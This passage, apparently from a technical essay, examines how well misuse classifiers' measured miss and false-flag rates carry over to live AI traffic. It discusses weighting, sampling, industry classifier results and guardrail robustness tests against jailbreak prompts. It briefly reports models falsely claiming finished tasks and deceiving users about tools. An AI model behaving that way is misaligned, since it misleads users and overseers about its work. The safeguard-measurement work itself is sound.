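| 20% | 8% to 28% | 0.8% to 20.8% |
| 50% | 5% to 55% | 0.5% to 50.5% |

The range is always *u* wide, and its upper limit can never be lower than *u*. If *u* is 20% and a developer cuts the measured FNR on the tested sources from 10% to 1%, the upper limit only drops from 28% to 20.8%. Testing a new source that covers half of the unfamiliar requests could lower it more.

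These bounds assume that *F* is known exactly. If *F* is estimated from 10 misses in 100 independent examples, with an interval of 5.5% to 17.4%, the range at a *u* of 20% widens to 4.4–33.9%.

In practice the developer knows little beyond the FNR for each source, within its interval, and the shares *w* are usually guesses. An estimate of *u*, the unfamiliar share, is probably too low if it is based on the harmful requests the classifier caught, because the classifier probably misses unfamiliar requests more often. Suppose 80 of 100 live harmful requests resemble the test set and the classifier misses 10% of them, while the other 20 are unfamiliar and it misses 60% of those. It catches 72 of the first group and 8 of the second, so an estimate based on the 80 caught requests would put *u* at 10%, when the true value is 20%. If the classifier missed every unfamiliar request, the estimate would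 be zero.

A developer should therefore publish the range for several values of *u* so that readers can apply their own. I would be skeptical of low values when a few people wrote the whole test, though no formula can determine the right value.

### Reweighting the test examples

Importance weighting applies the idea behind the mixture formula to individual examples. Each harmful test example gets a weight equal to how common such requests are in live misuse divided by how common they are in the test. The estimated live FNR is the total weight of the missed examples divided by the total weight of all harmful examples. When all examples from the same source have equal weight, this estimate reduces to the mixture formula.

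The cost is a loss of precision. Suppose 10 of 1,000 harmful test prompts are in a style that accounts for half of live misuse. Each of those ten gets a weight of 50, and each of the other 990 gets about 0.5. One more miss among the ten would raise the estimated FNR by five percentage points. For weighted examples, *FOSSIL* (2025) gives this formula:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

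Here it comes to about 40. In extreme cases there may be no usable precision. Error guarantees for importance weighting need the average squared weight to be finite, and *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that this condition often fails in practice.

Weighting also can't account for requests of a kind that the test lacks, because there are no examples to weight. Podkopaev and Ramdas make this point about training with weighted data, where the guarantees typically become vacuous if the original data does not cover the new data. The same is true of measurement, so weighting can correct the shares of the tested sources but can't reduce *u*.

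Even when the test set covers every kind of live request, the developer still has to estimate the weights. A common method is to train a model to tell test examples from live ones and convert its predicted odds into weights. For the FNR, this requires a representative sample of live harmful requests, which the developer lacks. The developer can use all live traffic instead if similar requests are equally likely to be harmful in the test set and in live traffic. But at a prevalence of 0.001%, a million live requests contain about ten harmful ones, so the estimated weights would be least reliable for harmful requests, which are the only ones used to calculate the FNR.

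Estimated weights can also fail without any obvious sign. Leong used them to adjust the uncertainty estimates of four safety classifiers after the incoming prompts changed. For three classifiers, the weighting model separated the old examples from the new ones perfectly and gave every old example the minimum permitted weight. Equal weights correct nothing, but they produce the highest possible effective sample size, 300 out of 300, so a developer who checked only that figure would have thought the weighting had worked very well.

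This was a harsh test, because the old examples were all benign and the new ones all harmful. But Leong also ran a control on one of the three classifiers with no change in the prompts, and 30% of the weights still fell to the minimum, partly because a model with 768 input dimensions was fitted to 500 examples. On the changed prompts, compressing the data to 32 dimensions made Llama Guard's weights vary again, with an effective sample size of about 20. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) also supports reducing the dimensions before weighting, though the compression could discard the features that distinguish one kind of misuse from another.

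### Checking whether test prompts look like live ones

A developer can test the match directly with a classifier two-sample test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure, which for prompts would go as follows:

1. Take equal numbers of test prompts and live prompts, and label each one by where it came from.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
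3. Train a new classifier on the training part to predict where a prompt came from.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would achieve.

With 1,000 independent held-out prompts, guessing averages 50% accuracy and exceeds 52.6% only about one time in 20, so a higher accuracy is evidence that the two groups differ. The developer can often see what the difference is by reading the prompts that the new classifier placed most confidently. The test can be sensitive with modest samples. In one of Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments, a small neural network told machine-learning papers on different subjects apart in every trial, with 138 to 394 held-out papers.

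Even if a classifier can tell test prompts from live traffic with high accuracy, the misuse classifier's error rates may be the same on both. Expert authors may end every prompt with a full stop while users rarely do, and a classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly using that difference. If punctuation doesn't affect the misuse classifier's decisions, both of its error rates will still hold on live traffic.

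A difference in prevalence can also produce a high accuracy. Suppose half of the test prompts are harmful, almost none of the live prompts are, and the requests within each class match exactly. A program that labeled every harmful prompt as test and every benign one as live would be right about 75% of the time, even though the FNR and FPR would be the same on the test set and live traffic. Benign test prompts therefore have to be compared with benign live ones, and harmful with harmful.

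Even when accuracy is near 50%, a low error rate could differ substantially between the two groups. If the best possible classifier could tell two equal-sized groups apart with accuracy *a*, any error rate could differ between them by up to 2*a* − 1. An accuracy of 51% therefore allows a difference of up to two percentage points. That might be tolerable for an FNR of 10%, but it is 20 times an FPR of 0.1%. The classifier that the developer trained may also be worse than the best possible one, in which case the true limit is higher than its accuracy implies.

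For harmful requests, the developer again has only those that an existing check caught. If these look just like the test prompts, that may be because the check is good at catching such requests.

Several methods come closer to what the developer wants to know:

- *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) compares a model's outputs on the two groups instead of the inputs. A difference in punctuation that leaves the scores alone then goes unnoticed, as it should. On live traffic with very little harm, however, nearly all of the scores belong to benign requests, so the comparison mostly concerns the FPR.
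- Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, train a group of classifiers to agree on the training data and disagree on the new data. If they can disagree a lot, the training data does not determine the right answers on the new data, and errors there are more likely.
- Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, found that classifiers trained to tell old data from new tended to help in judging whether a change was damaging as well as in describing it.

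None of these measures an error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas use the right criterion, which is to raise an alarm only when a model's error on new data exceeds its earlier error by more than a chosen tolerance. But their method needs correct labels for at least some of the new data.

### Can synthetic data bound the true error?

Since labelled misuse is so scarce, it would be very useful if generated examples could stand in for it with a mathematical guarantee. Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, offer a guarantee of this sort. They start with a small set of real labelled examples and a generator that can produce as many synthetic ones as needed. They divide the space of possible inputs into regions, one around each real example, and compare the model's errors on the synthetic and real examples in each region. With a chosen level of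 confidence,

true error ≥ (√(*E* − *M* − *B* + *D*) − √*D*)²

*E* is the model's error on the synthetic examples, and *M* is the average difference between its errors on synthetic and real examples in the same region. *B* allows for the small number of real examples, and *D* for the finite number of synthetic ones. With a very large synthetic set, *D* disappears and the bound becomes *E* − *M* − *B*. The method searches for synthetic examples that maximize this bound.

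The result is a lower bound. Applied to misuse, it could show that a classifier misses at least 8% of harmful requests, but a developer who wants to claim the classifier is good enough needs an upper bound. Hoang Thanh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no computable upper bound.

The theorem also relies on assumptions that rare misuse is unlikely to meet:

- The real examples must be independent draws from the population of interest, which here means live misuse. Expert-written prompts don't qualify, and neither do the requests that an existing classifier caught.
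- The synthetic examples must fall into the regions in the same proportions as real ones would, apart from chance. Those proportions are unknown, so the method takes them from the generator and then evens out the counts. The stated confidence is therefore not strictly guaranteed.
- There must be enough real examples. With 500 of them and one region each, *B* is at least 5.5 percentage points if the developer allows it a 5% risk of error. With 30 it is at least 22 points, so the bound says nothing unless the classifier misses more than 22% of the synthetic requests.

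Hoang Thanh and colleagues recommend several hundred labelled examples. At a prevalence of 0.001%, 30 million requests would contain an average of only 300 harmful ones. A developer who had a random sample of 300 harmful requests could estimate the FNR by running the classifier on them. If it missed 30, the estimate would be 10%, with an interval of 7.1% to 13.9%.

The experiments give limited support for the lower bound. Across eight models on each of three tabular datasets, covering credit-card defaults, bank marketing and incomes, the bound was always below the true error, but never by more than 4.5 percentage points. However, the generator in those tests was trained on the same large dataset that supplied the true error, which a developer short of data would not have. In an appendix, the researchers trained generators on only the small real set. For a neural network on the bank data,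 unselected examples from one such generator gave an error of 46.5%, while the true error was 10.5% and the lower bound was 8.3%. The researchers have not tried the method on text.

*Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) argues that synthetic examples of a rare class can't be used to validate themselves, and that any check needs real data withheld from the generator. Its proposed test splits the real examples of each class in half, gives one half to the generator, and checks whether each synthetic example's nearest neighbour in the other half belongs to the rare class. Applied to misuse, the test could identify generated "harmful" prompts that are closer to real benign prompts than to real harmful ones, but it could not reveal a kind of misuse missing from both halves.

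Synthetic prompts are still useful for finding weaknesses. If experts agree that a generated request is realistic and violates the policy, and the classifier misses it, the developer has found a real gap. The developer can measure how often live users exploit that gap only from live traffic.

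## Evidence on whether measured rates carry over

The most direct way to test whether error rates carry over is to run the same classifier at the same threshold on a test set and on live traffic, then compare the rates. Anthropic has published figures that come close to this comparison for false flags. Misses are much harder to compare, so the evidence on them is indirect.

### False flags on WildChat and in production

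WildChat is a public collection of about a million real conversations with older ChatGPT models. Nobody wrote them to test a classifier, so they should resemble ordinary traffic more closely than synthetic prompts do. Anthropic used WildChat to set thresholds for classifiers meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes four such systems. The older design uses one classifier for the request and another for the reply, while the "exchange classifier" reads both together. Anthropic set the thresholds so that each of these two systems refused 0.1% of WildChat, then measured the share of production traffic each refused in its first week of deployment. The other two systems are cascades, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more.

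| System | How Anthropic set the threshold | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 0.1% of WildChat | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.1% of WildChat | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Second stage alone at 0.1% of WildChat | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | No WildChat target given | 0.050% |

A developer relying on the WildChat figure would have expected 10,000 refusals on 10 million requests. The separate classifiers would have made about 7,300 and the exchange classifier about 3,800, so the forecast was too high by factors of 1.4 and 2.6. That is accurate enough to decide whether a service can tolerate the false flags. But if Anthropic was willing to refuse 0.1% of live traffic, it could have lowered both thresholds and perhaps caught more harmful requests.

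The same comparison isn't possible for the two-stage cascade, which refuses an exchange only if the first classifier escalates it and the second then flags it. Anthropic set the first classifier to escalate the vast majority of its red-teaming examples, and the second to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. The cascade would therefore refuse at most 0.1% of WildChat, and possibly much less, because the second classifier runs only on what the first escalates. The cascade's actual rate on WildChat is unknown, so we can't tell whether its 0.036% rate in production was a drop.

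The paper gives no WildChat target for the cascade with a probe. The cascade's 0.05% rate comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which Anthropic ran the system on live traffic and recorded its decisions without acting on them. Anthropic may have chosen the threshold with production traffic in mind. If so, the 0.05% is partly a design choice and not a test of any forecast.

Even the two cleaner comparisons are of flag rates rather than FPRs, because the paper does not separate correct refusals from false ones. False flags can't outnumber flags, so the exchange classifier's live FPR was at most about 0.038%. On WildChat, too, the FPR may have been lower than the flag rate. If 0.03% of WildChat consisted of harmful requests that the separate classifiers correctly refused, and production traffic had almost none, the classifiers' FPR would have been about 0.07% in both places. The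 whole drop in flag rate would then have come from the difference in prevalence.

The size of the calibration sample also matters, but the paper does not give it. If Anthropic used 10,000 conversations, the 0.1% target is 10 refusals, and the true rate on conversations like WildChat's could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Sampling error could then explain the separate classifiers' 0.073%. With 100,000 conversations, the range would be about 0.08% to 0.12%, and both production rates would fall below it. The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, so differences between those models' users may explain part of the gap between 0.073% and 0.038%.

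Classifiers with the same overall refusal rate can still differ in how often they wrongly flag a particular group of users. Anthropic set a probe and two fine-tuned classifiers each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and found that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests. A chemist could therefore get more false flags after a switch to the probe.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a stand-in for production traffic in another way. They had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, and an automated grader counted undesirable replies in 19 categories, such as sexual content or false claims of having finished a task. On average, the rates were within roughly a factor of three of those in production. The rates in Anthropic's two comparisons are also within that factor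 of each other, but they concern a classifier's refusals rather than a model's replies.

WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger in six categories than in the others. Sheahan and Carroll associate these six with agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The errors were probably larger because WildChat contains little of this work. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages. A misuse classifier calibrated on such short chats could easily have a different FPR on long agent sessions, where its input includes code, search results and files.

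Two comparisons from one company are limited evidence. Still, a developer who calibrates on real conversations can reasonably plan for a live flag rate within a factor of three of the target, if the service is mostly ordinary chat. The developer can check the actual rate within days of launch by counting flags.

### Anthropic's nuclear classifier before and after deployment

The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA had a much weaker test for false flags, because the harmful and benign prompts in it were all synthetic. After its staff had spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment, the agency gave Anthropic a list of indicators meant to distinguish talk of weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and repeatedly refined its approach after the agency checked the results on the test prompts.

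In the published test, about 73% of the prompts were harmful. The classifier detected 94.8% of these and flagged none of the benign prompts. FedScoop reported a total of more than 300 prompts. The smallest counts that fit that total and the published percentages are 12 misses among about 230 harmful prompts, which would give a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.9% for the false negative rate. With only about 80 benign prompts, the result is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 3.7%.

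These limits are probably too optimistic. They are valid only if the prompts are independent, but Anthropic generated them from a shared set of examples, so many may be variants of one another. The limits are also valid only if nobody had adjusted the classifier to the test prompts. Anthropic does not say whether it wrote new prompts for each round of refinement. If it reused the old ones, later rounds partly measured how well it had fixed known errors.

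The classifier produced no false positives on eighty prompts, and Anthropic took this as a sign that it would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Eighty prompts are too few to support that conclusion. When Anthropic experimentally added the classifier to its safeguards and ran it on a percentage of Claude traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

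These false flags are compatible with the clean test result, because a test written in advance can miss a topic that users start to discuss later. A further check, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless, so the errors may not have affected the users. But that check can't recover a harmful conversation that the classifier never flagged.

Anthropic says that its classifier performed well on real traffic, even though that traffic was "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic prompts. The company has seen data that outsiders have not, so its opinion is some evidence. But it has not published the number of conversations the classifier read, the number it flagged, or the share of flags that were correct. Those figures would let readers calculate the live flag rate and precision, and so judge how well the classifier performed.

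The only correct flags that Anthropic describes came from its own red-teamers, who were sending deliberately concerning prompts to its models and did not know about the classifier. This is a better test than if they had tailored their prompts to the classifier. The flags also show that the classifier was working in the production system, where a deployment fault can disable a good classifier. But prompts written by professional testers are still authored examples, even if they arrive through the same channel as real requests. Anthropic also does not report how many of those prompts the classifier missed, so there is no published FNR even for this small group.

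### Misses on newly written prompts

To show directly that an FNR carries over, a developer would have to publish it for both a test set and confirmed real misuse, using the same classifier and threshold. A limited web search found no published FNR on confirmed real misuse for any AI company's classifier. One may exist, and companies may well have internal estimates. Outsiders can't measure this rate themselves because, as Mariaccia and colleagues point out, they have no access to the leading AI companies' monitoring systems.

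The next best evidence comes from testing the same classifiers on two different sets of prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tested ten openly available classifiers on public prompts and on prompts written for the study. The main result is that accuracy fell on the new prompts, from 91.0% to 33.8% for Qwen3Guard-8B.

Accuracy is a misleading way to compare these sets because their shares of benign prompts differ so much. The study's counts by category imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were benign, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A classifier that rarely flags anything is therefore less accurate on the new set, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both.

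The published figures are detailed enough to separate the two effects. The study reports each classifier's accuracy on both sets and its overall accuracy on harmful and on benign prompts. Combined with the counts, these figures determine the FNR on each set to within a few points. The FNRs below are ranges because the study does not report how each classifier handled the 10 benign new prompts. Uninterpretable answers count as misses.

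| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | FNR, public | FNR, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 9–10% | 64–71% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 17–18% | 50–57% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 47–54% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 78–79% | 73–81% |

Qwen3Guard-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B got much worse at catching harmful prompts on the new set. LlamaGuard-3-8B missed nearly four-fifths of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point fall in accuracy came almost entirely from the new set's shortage of benign prompts. The same shortage explains the 6.5-point fall for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. The paper's claim that every classifier got substantially worse on new prompts is therefore wrong if "worse" means missing a larger share of the harmful prompts.

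Qwen3Guard-8B had the lowest FNR on public prompts and the largest increase on the new ones. A developer who chose it for its public results would have expected it to miss about one harmful prompt in ten, but it missed about two in three of the new harmful prompts. The two classifiers whose FNRs barely changed were already missing half or more of the harmful public prompts.

Neither set consists of live misuse. Many of the public prompts are jailbreaks that real people wrote in 2022 and 2023, but they are old and widely shared, and nobody has shown that they resemble current misuse of a deployed service. The new prompts were written for the study, and the paper acknowledges that they may favour styles of attack its author expected to succeed. They are also single messages in English.

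The result is better read as a measure of how much an FNR can depend on the test set. If live misuse were split evenly between the two kinds of prompt, Qwen3Guard-8B's FNR would be nearly 40%. If only a fifth resembled the new prompts, the FNR would be about 21%. The FNR of the selected Gemini probe, a classifier built by a large developer, varies similarly, from about 2% to 42% across attack sources.

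### A shifted test in a 2026 competition

Competitions provide another check, because the organisers hold back the test data and can make it differ from the training data. PAN, which runs text-analysis competitions, included a safety task in 2026. Entrants received a user's query and an AI model's written reasoning, and had to classify the reasoning as safe or unsafe. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports one entrant's results before and after this change in the data.

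A fine-tuned language model, XLM-RoBERTa, had the best score on validation data, which resembled its training data, but its score fell from 0.834 there to 0.448 on the test. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. Tossing a coin would score 0.45 to 0.50 if the rarer class made up at least a fifth of the test, so the model did about as well as chance.

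The training examples were all in one language, averaged 40 to 56 reasoning steps, and were typically roughly 10,000 characters long. The test examples came in more than 15 languages, averaged five steps, and were typically 424 characters long. Few developers would expect a classifier to handle all these differences at once, but a service that trains on long English documents and then opens to short messages worldwide could face a similar shift.

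Condrey calls this a "validation illusion", in which validation favours models that rely on features absent from the test, and says that the model with the highest validation score had the lowest test score. The paper's table doesn't support the second claim:

| Method | Validation F1 | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Word-frequency model | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Rule that looks for refusals | 0.624 | 0.350 |
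| Model using 28 text features | 0.502 | 0.362 |

The two best methods in validation were also the two best on the test, in reverse order. All four methods scored lower on the test, by 0.14 to 0.39. A comparison of only four methods is weak evidence about rankings, but it suggests that validation results can help a developer discard poor candidates even when they badly overstate how well the best one will perform.

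Condrey's final entry used a general language model and simple rules instead of a classifier trained on the competition's examples, and it scored 0.660. One component, which checked separately whether the query was harmful and whether the reasoning contained a refusal, scored 0.640 by itself. The paper gives no validation scores for these methods, so their higher test scores are not evidence that their performance fell less from validation to test.

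PAN's test also differs from live misuse, because the task labels a model's reasoning, whereas a misuse classifier usually reads requests. Some of the fall in F1 may come from a different share of unsafe examples in the test, and separate FNRs and FPRs would have shown how much. An entrant in the competition wrote the paper, although the competition scored the test predictions.

### Synthetic scans that tracked real ones

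Results on substitute test sets are not always misleading. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in chest scans, then compared the results on 16,761 real image slices with those on the same number of slices from an image generator. The table gives averages over five classifiers. The two error rates are calculated from the published figures, and the FPRs are approximate.

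| | Real slices | Synthetic slices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.60% | 98.69% |
| Recall | 99.35% | 98.47% |
| Precision | 99.03% | 96.43% |
| FNR | 0.65% | 1.53% |
| FPR | about 0.3% | about 1.2% |

Accuracy and recall on the synthetic slices were within a percentage point of the real results. A hospital with only the synthetic set would have correctly concluded that the classifiers detected the disease very well.

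The agreement is less impressive for someone who has to plan around errors, because the synthetic set overstated the FNR by a factor of 2.4 and the FPR by a factor of about four. The FNR is close to zero, so a difference of less than one percentage point in recall more than doubles it. On 10 million benign requests, a misuse classifier with an FPR of 1.2% would produce about 90,000 more false flags than one with an FPR of 0.3%.

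Ibrahim and colleagues also looked at subgroups defined by sex and age, which is closer to the problem of rare harm because some subgroups had very few scans. They used a large real test set of 71,037 slices as the reference and compared how closely a synthetic set and a small real set matched it. In subgroups with fewer than 1,500 slices in the small real set, the synthetic set was more accurate, with an average error in the Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.081, compared with 0.183 for the small real set. In larger subgroups, the small real set was more accurate, with an error of 0.070, compared with 0.178 for the synthetic set.

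One would expect this if synthetic examples are plentiful but have a fixed bias, while real examples lack that bias but are scarce. With few enough real examples, noise causes more error than the bias does. The noise was also greater than the number of slices suggests, because the small real set came from only 187 patients, and slices from one patient are not independent. The synthetic set ranked the subgroups by recall in the same order as the large real set, although only seven subgroups had enough data for that comparison.

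A developer of a misuse classifier can't count on similar agreement. The researchers trained their generator on 62,829 real slices, which make up about 72% of the pool from which they drew both real test sets. The generator had learned from many of the scans its results were compared with, which probably made the agreement look better than it would on new patients. No developer has tens of thousands of confirmed harmful requests to train a generator on, and one who did would have little need for synthetic requests.

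Diseases also don't change in response to scanners, so a synthetic scan made from last year's patients can remain realistic for a long time. People seeking help with an attack, however, may change their wording as soon as a classifier blocks them.

### OpenAI's forecasts from production conversations

OpenAI has gone further than any of these studies in checking forecasts against live traffic, but the forecasts are about how often its models misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

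1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated grader to measure how often the replies misbehave in each category.
4. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 categories before looking at the production results. The categories range from sexual content to deceiving users about tools.

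The comparison set was OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are production prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts test only some of the categories. Among those whose live rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, forecasts from ordinary conversations got the direction of the change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts, which is barely better than guessing. Across all categories with a change of that size, the forecasts from ordinary conversations were right 84% of the time.

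Error rates on the challenging prompts were a poor guide to rates on live traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also states that these error rates do not represent average production traffic. A classifier's FPR on hard negatives has the same limitation.

The forecasts of the actual rates were less convincing. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a crude forecast would correlate well because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. A better test is whether the forecasts are more accurate than assuming that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories and no better overall. They did better in the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where they were more accurate in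 8.

The largest error was a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would show "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its search tool as a calculator, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2. If a safety classifier's false positive rate were underestimated by that much, a rate that seemed tolerable in testing would be unworkable on live traffic.

Most of the large errors came from step 2, because the researchers could not fully reproduce the tools and other conditions that the model would have in production. When they removed that source of error and left only the difference between old and new conversations, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for estimates of a classifier's FPR, because a classifier that reads only requests needs no simulated replies. A developer can run it on last month's requests exactly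 as it would run on next month's, so the main risk is a change in what users ask.

Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, because rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. Their data exclude business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. A developer who calibrates a classifier on a sample with similar exclusions has no evidence about its error rates on the excluded traffic, some of which may contain a different share of misuse.

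OpenAI has begun to publish forecasts of how often a model will violate its policies before releasing the model. The GPT-5.4 system card estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. This estimate covers only the model, and OpenAI expects a lower rate in production because other safeguards will stop some violations before they reach users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the forecasting method as an addition to targeted evaluations and red-teaming.

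None of this shows that a false negative rate would carry over. OpenAI used the same automated grader before and after release, so any kind of violation the grader overlooks would be missing from both the forecast and the live rate, and the two could match exactly even if both were too low. Comparing a misuse classifier's flag rates on old and new traffic wouldn't reveal missed violations either, because misses barely affect those rates.

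## Estimating missed cases on live traffic

Reviewing flagged requests gives a live classifier's precision but not its FNR, which also depends on the harmful requests that nobody flagged. A classifier can have high precision and still miss most of the harmful content. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) used the moderation decisions that the social network Bluesky publishes. They read 1,000 posts that Bluesky's default moderation service had labelled and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. They also read 1,000 random posts and found that the service had labelled only 22.2% of those they judged harmful. Some of these misses may be disagreements about the policy, since the researchers judged the posts themselves.

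A thousand random posts were enough for a rough estimate of recall because harmful posts are fairly common on a social network. At a prevalence of 0.001%, a sample of 1,000 requests would have about a 1% chance of containing any harmful ones.

### Stratified sampling

A developer can do better than random sampling by looking harder where misses are more likely:

1. Divide all requests into groups, or *strata*, using something known about every request, usually the classifier's score.
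2. Draw a random sample from each group and have reviewers label it.
3. Multiply the harmful share of each sample by the size of its group.
4. Add up the results for the groups that the classifier passed.

If group *i* has *N* requests, and reviewers find *h* harmful ones among the *n* they read, then

estimated misses = *N*₁ × *h*₁ ÷ *n*₁ + *N*₂ × *h*₂ ÷ *n*₂ + …

estimated recall = caught ÷ (caught + estimated misses)

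The table applies this to an invented service with 10 million requests, where reviewers read everything the classifier flagged.

| Group | Requests | Reviewed | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 5,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Just below the threshold | 95,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 190 |
| All others | 9,900,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 250 harmful requests, of which the classifier caught 60, so recall is 24% and the FNR is 76%.

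The zero in the last row is only weak evidence that the classifier misses few harmful requests. By the rule of three, finding nothing in 5,000 reviews is compatible with about 5,900 harmful requests in that group, which would put recall at about 1%. To reduce the 5,900 to 60, reviewers would have to read about 495,000 requests from the group and find nothing harmful. Even if the classifier were good and the group held only 10 harmful requests, this would fail about 40% of the time, because the sample would include at least one of them.

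A service that receives 10 million requests a day could spread the work over 99 days by reviewing 5,000 requests a day, for a total of 495,000. The combined result would measure the classifier's average performance over that period, which could hide a recent decline.

Finding four harmful requests in 2,000 reviews from the middle group is consistent with a total of about 74 to 487 in that group, so recall could be between 11% and 45% even if the last group contained no harmful requests.

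Estimates of recall also tend to be too high. In one scenario in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012), true recall was 25% but the estimates averaged 31%. The bias was larger when harmful items were rarer, samples smaller or recall lower. To see why, suppose the invented service's last group really holds 500 harmful requests, so that true recall is 8%, and the middle group's estimate stays at 190 misses. A sample of 5,000 from the last group has a 78% chance of containing no harmful requests, in which case the developer reports 24% recall. Otherwise the sample usually contains one, which counts as 1,980 misses and lowers the estimate to 2.7%. Over many samples, the estimates average about 19%. A developer should therefore publish the interval and the counts from each group, and treat the point estimate with suspicion when the sample from the largest group contains no harmful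 requests.

#### How much the groups help

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) tested stratified sampling on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. A crude keyword filter was nearly 95% accurate on these comments but caught only a third of the toxic ones. The paper then compared how many labels different sampling designs needed to estimate the toxic share of the unflagged comments to within a fifth of its value. The best stratified design needed about half as many labels as random sampling, while the worst gave no reduction. On comments from six Reddit communities, stratified sampling reduced the number of labels by 15% to 42%.

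Wei and colleagues recommend dividing the comments by score into groups of equal size and labelling a small pilot sample from each. They then divide the remaining labels among the groups in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its pilot labels. A pilot with no harmful examples would have a standard deviation of zero, and its group would get no more labels, so they add one imaginary harmful example and one imaginary benign example to every pilot. This is essential for rare misuse, because a pilot from low-scoring traffic will almost always contain no harmful examples.

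The same rule shows why stratification can't remove most of the review work. If the last group in the table held 10 harmful requests, the rule would assign it about 70% of the reviews, and nearly all of those reviews would be of benign requests.

False-negative rates are comparable only between studies that define the term the same way. Wei and colleagues use it for the harmful share of the content that a filter passed. The table's figures give a rate of 0.0019% (190 in 9,995,000) under their definition and 76% under the one used here.

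### Importance sampling

Importance sampling does the same job without fixed groups. Each request has its own chance of selection, which rises with its score, and each harmful request that turns up counts for more if its chance was small:

estimated misses = (1 ÷ *m*) × the sum of 1 ÷ *p* over the missed requests found

Here *m* is the number of draws and *p* is the chance that a single draw picks that request. With 7,000 draws, a miss with a 1 in 190,000 chance per draw counts as about 27 misses, and one with a 1 in 19.8 million chance counts as about 2,800. The estimate is unbiased even if the score is poor, as long as every request has a known chance above zero of being picked, but a poor score makes it less precise.

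Pinterest has used this method every day for over a year to measure the share of views that go to policy-violating content (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). The chance of drawing an item rises with its number of views and its risk score, and a small constant added to the score ensures that every item can be drawn. A language model labels the sample, which made the process about 15 times faster than human review and cut its cost by more than a factor of 10. The team also checks whether a few heavily weighted violations account for most of a day's estimate. To estimate recall, a developer could sample passed requests in the same way and combine the estimated number of misses with the number of confirmed catches.

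Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, go further and improve the sampling as the labels come in. Their method, designed for image categories that make up 0.1% of a collection or less, repeats four steps:

1. Use the labels so far to convert the classifier's scores into probabilities that an image belongs to the category.
2. Work out which chances of selection would estimate the F-score most precisely, given those probabilities.
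3. Draw and label a new batch, twice as large as the last.
4. Update the estimate.

It matched the estimates of competing methods with as few as a tenth of the labels. It could estimate an F1 score with a standard error of about 0.07 from as few as 100 labels.

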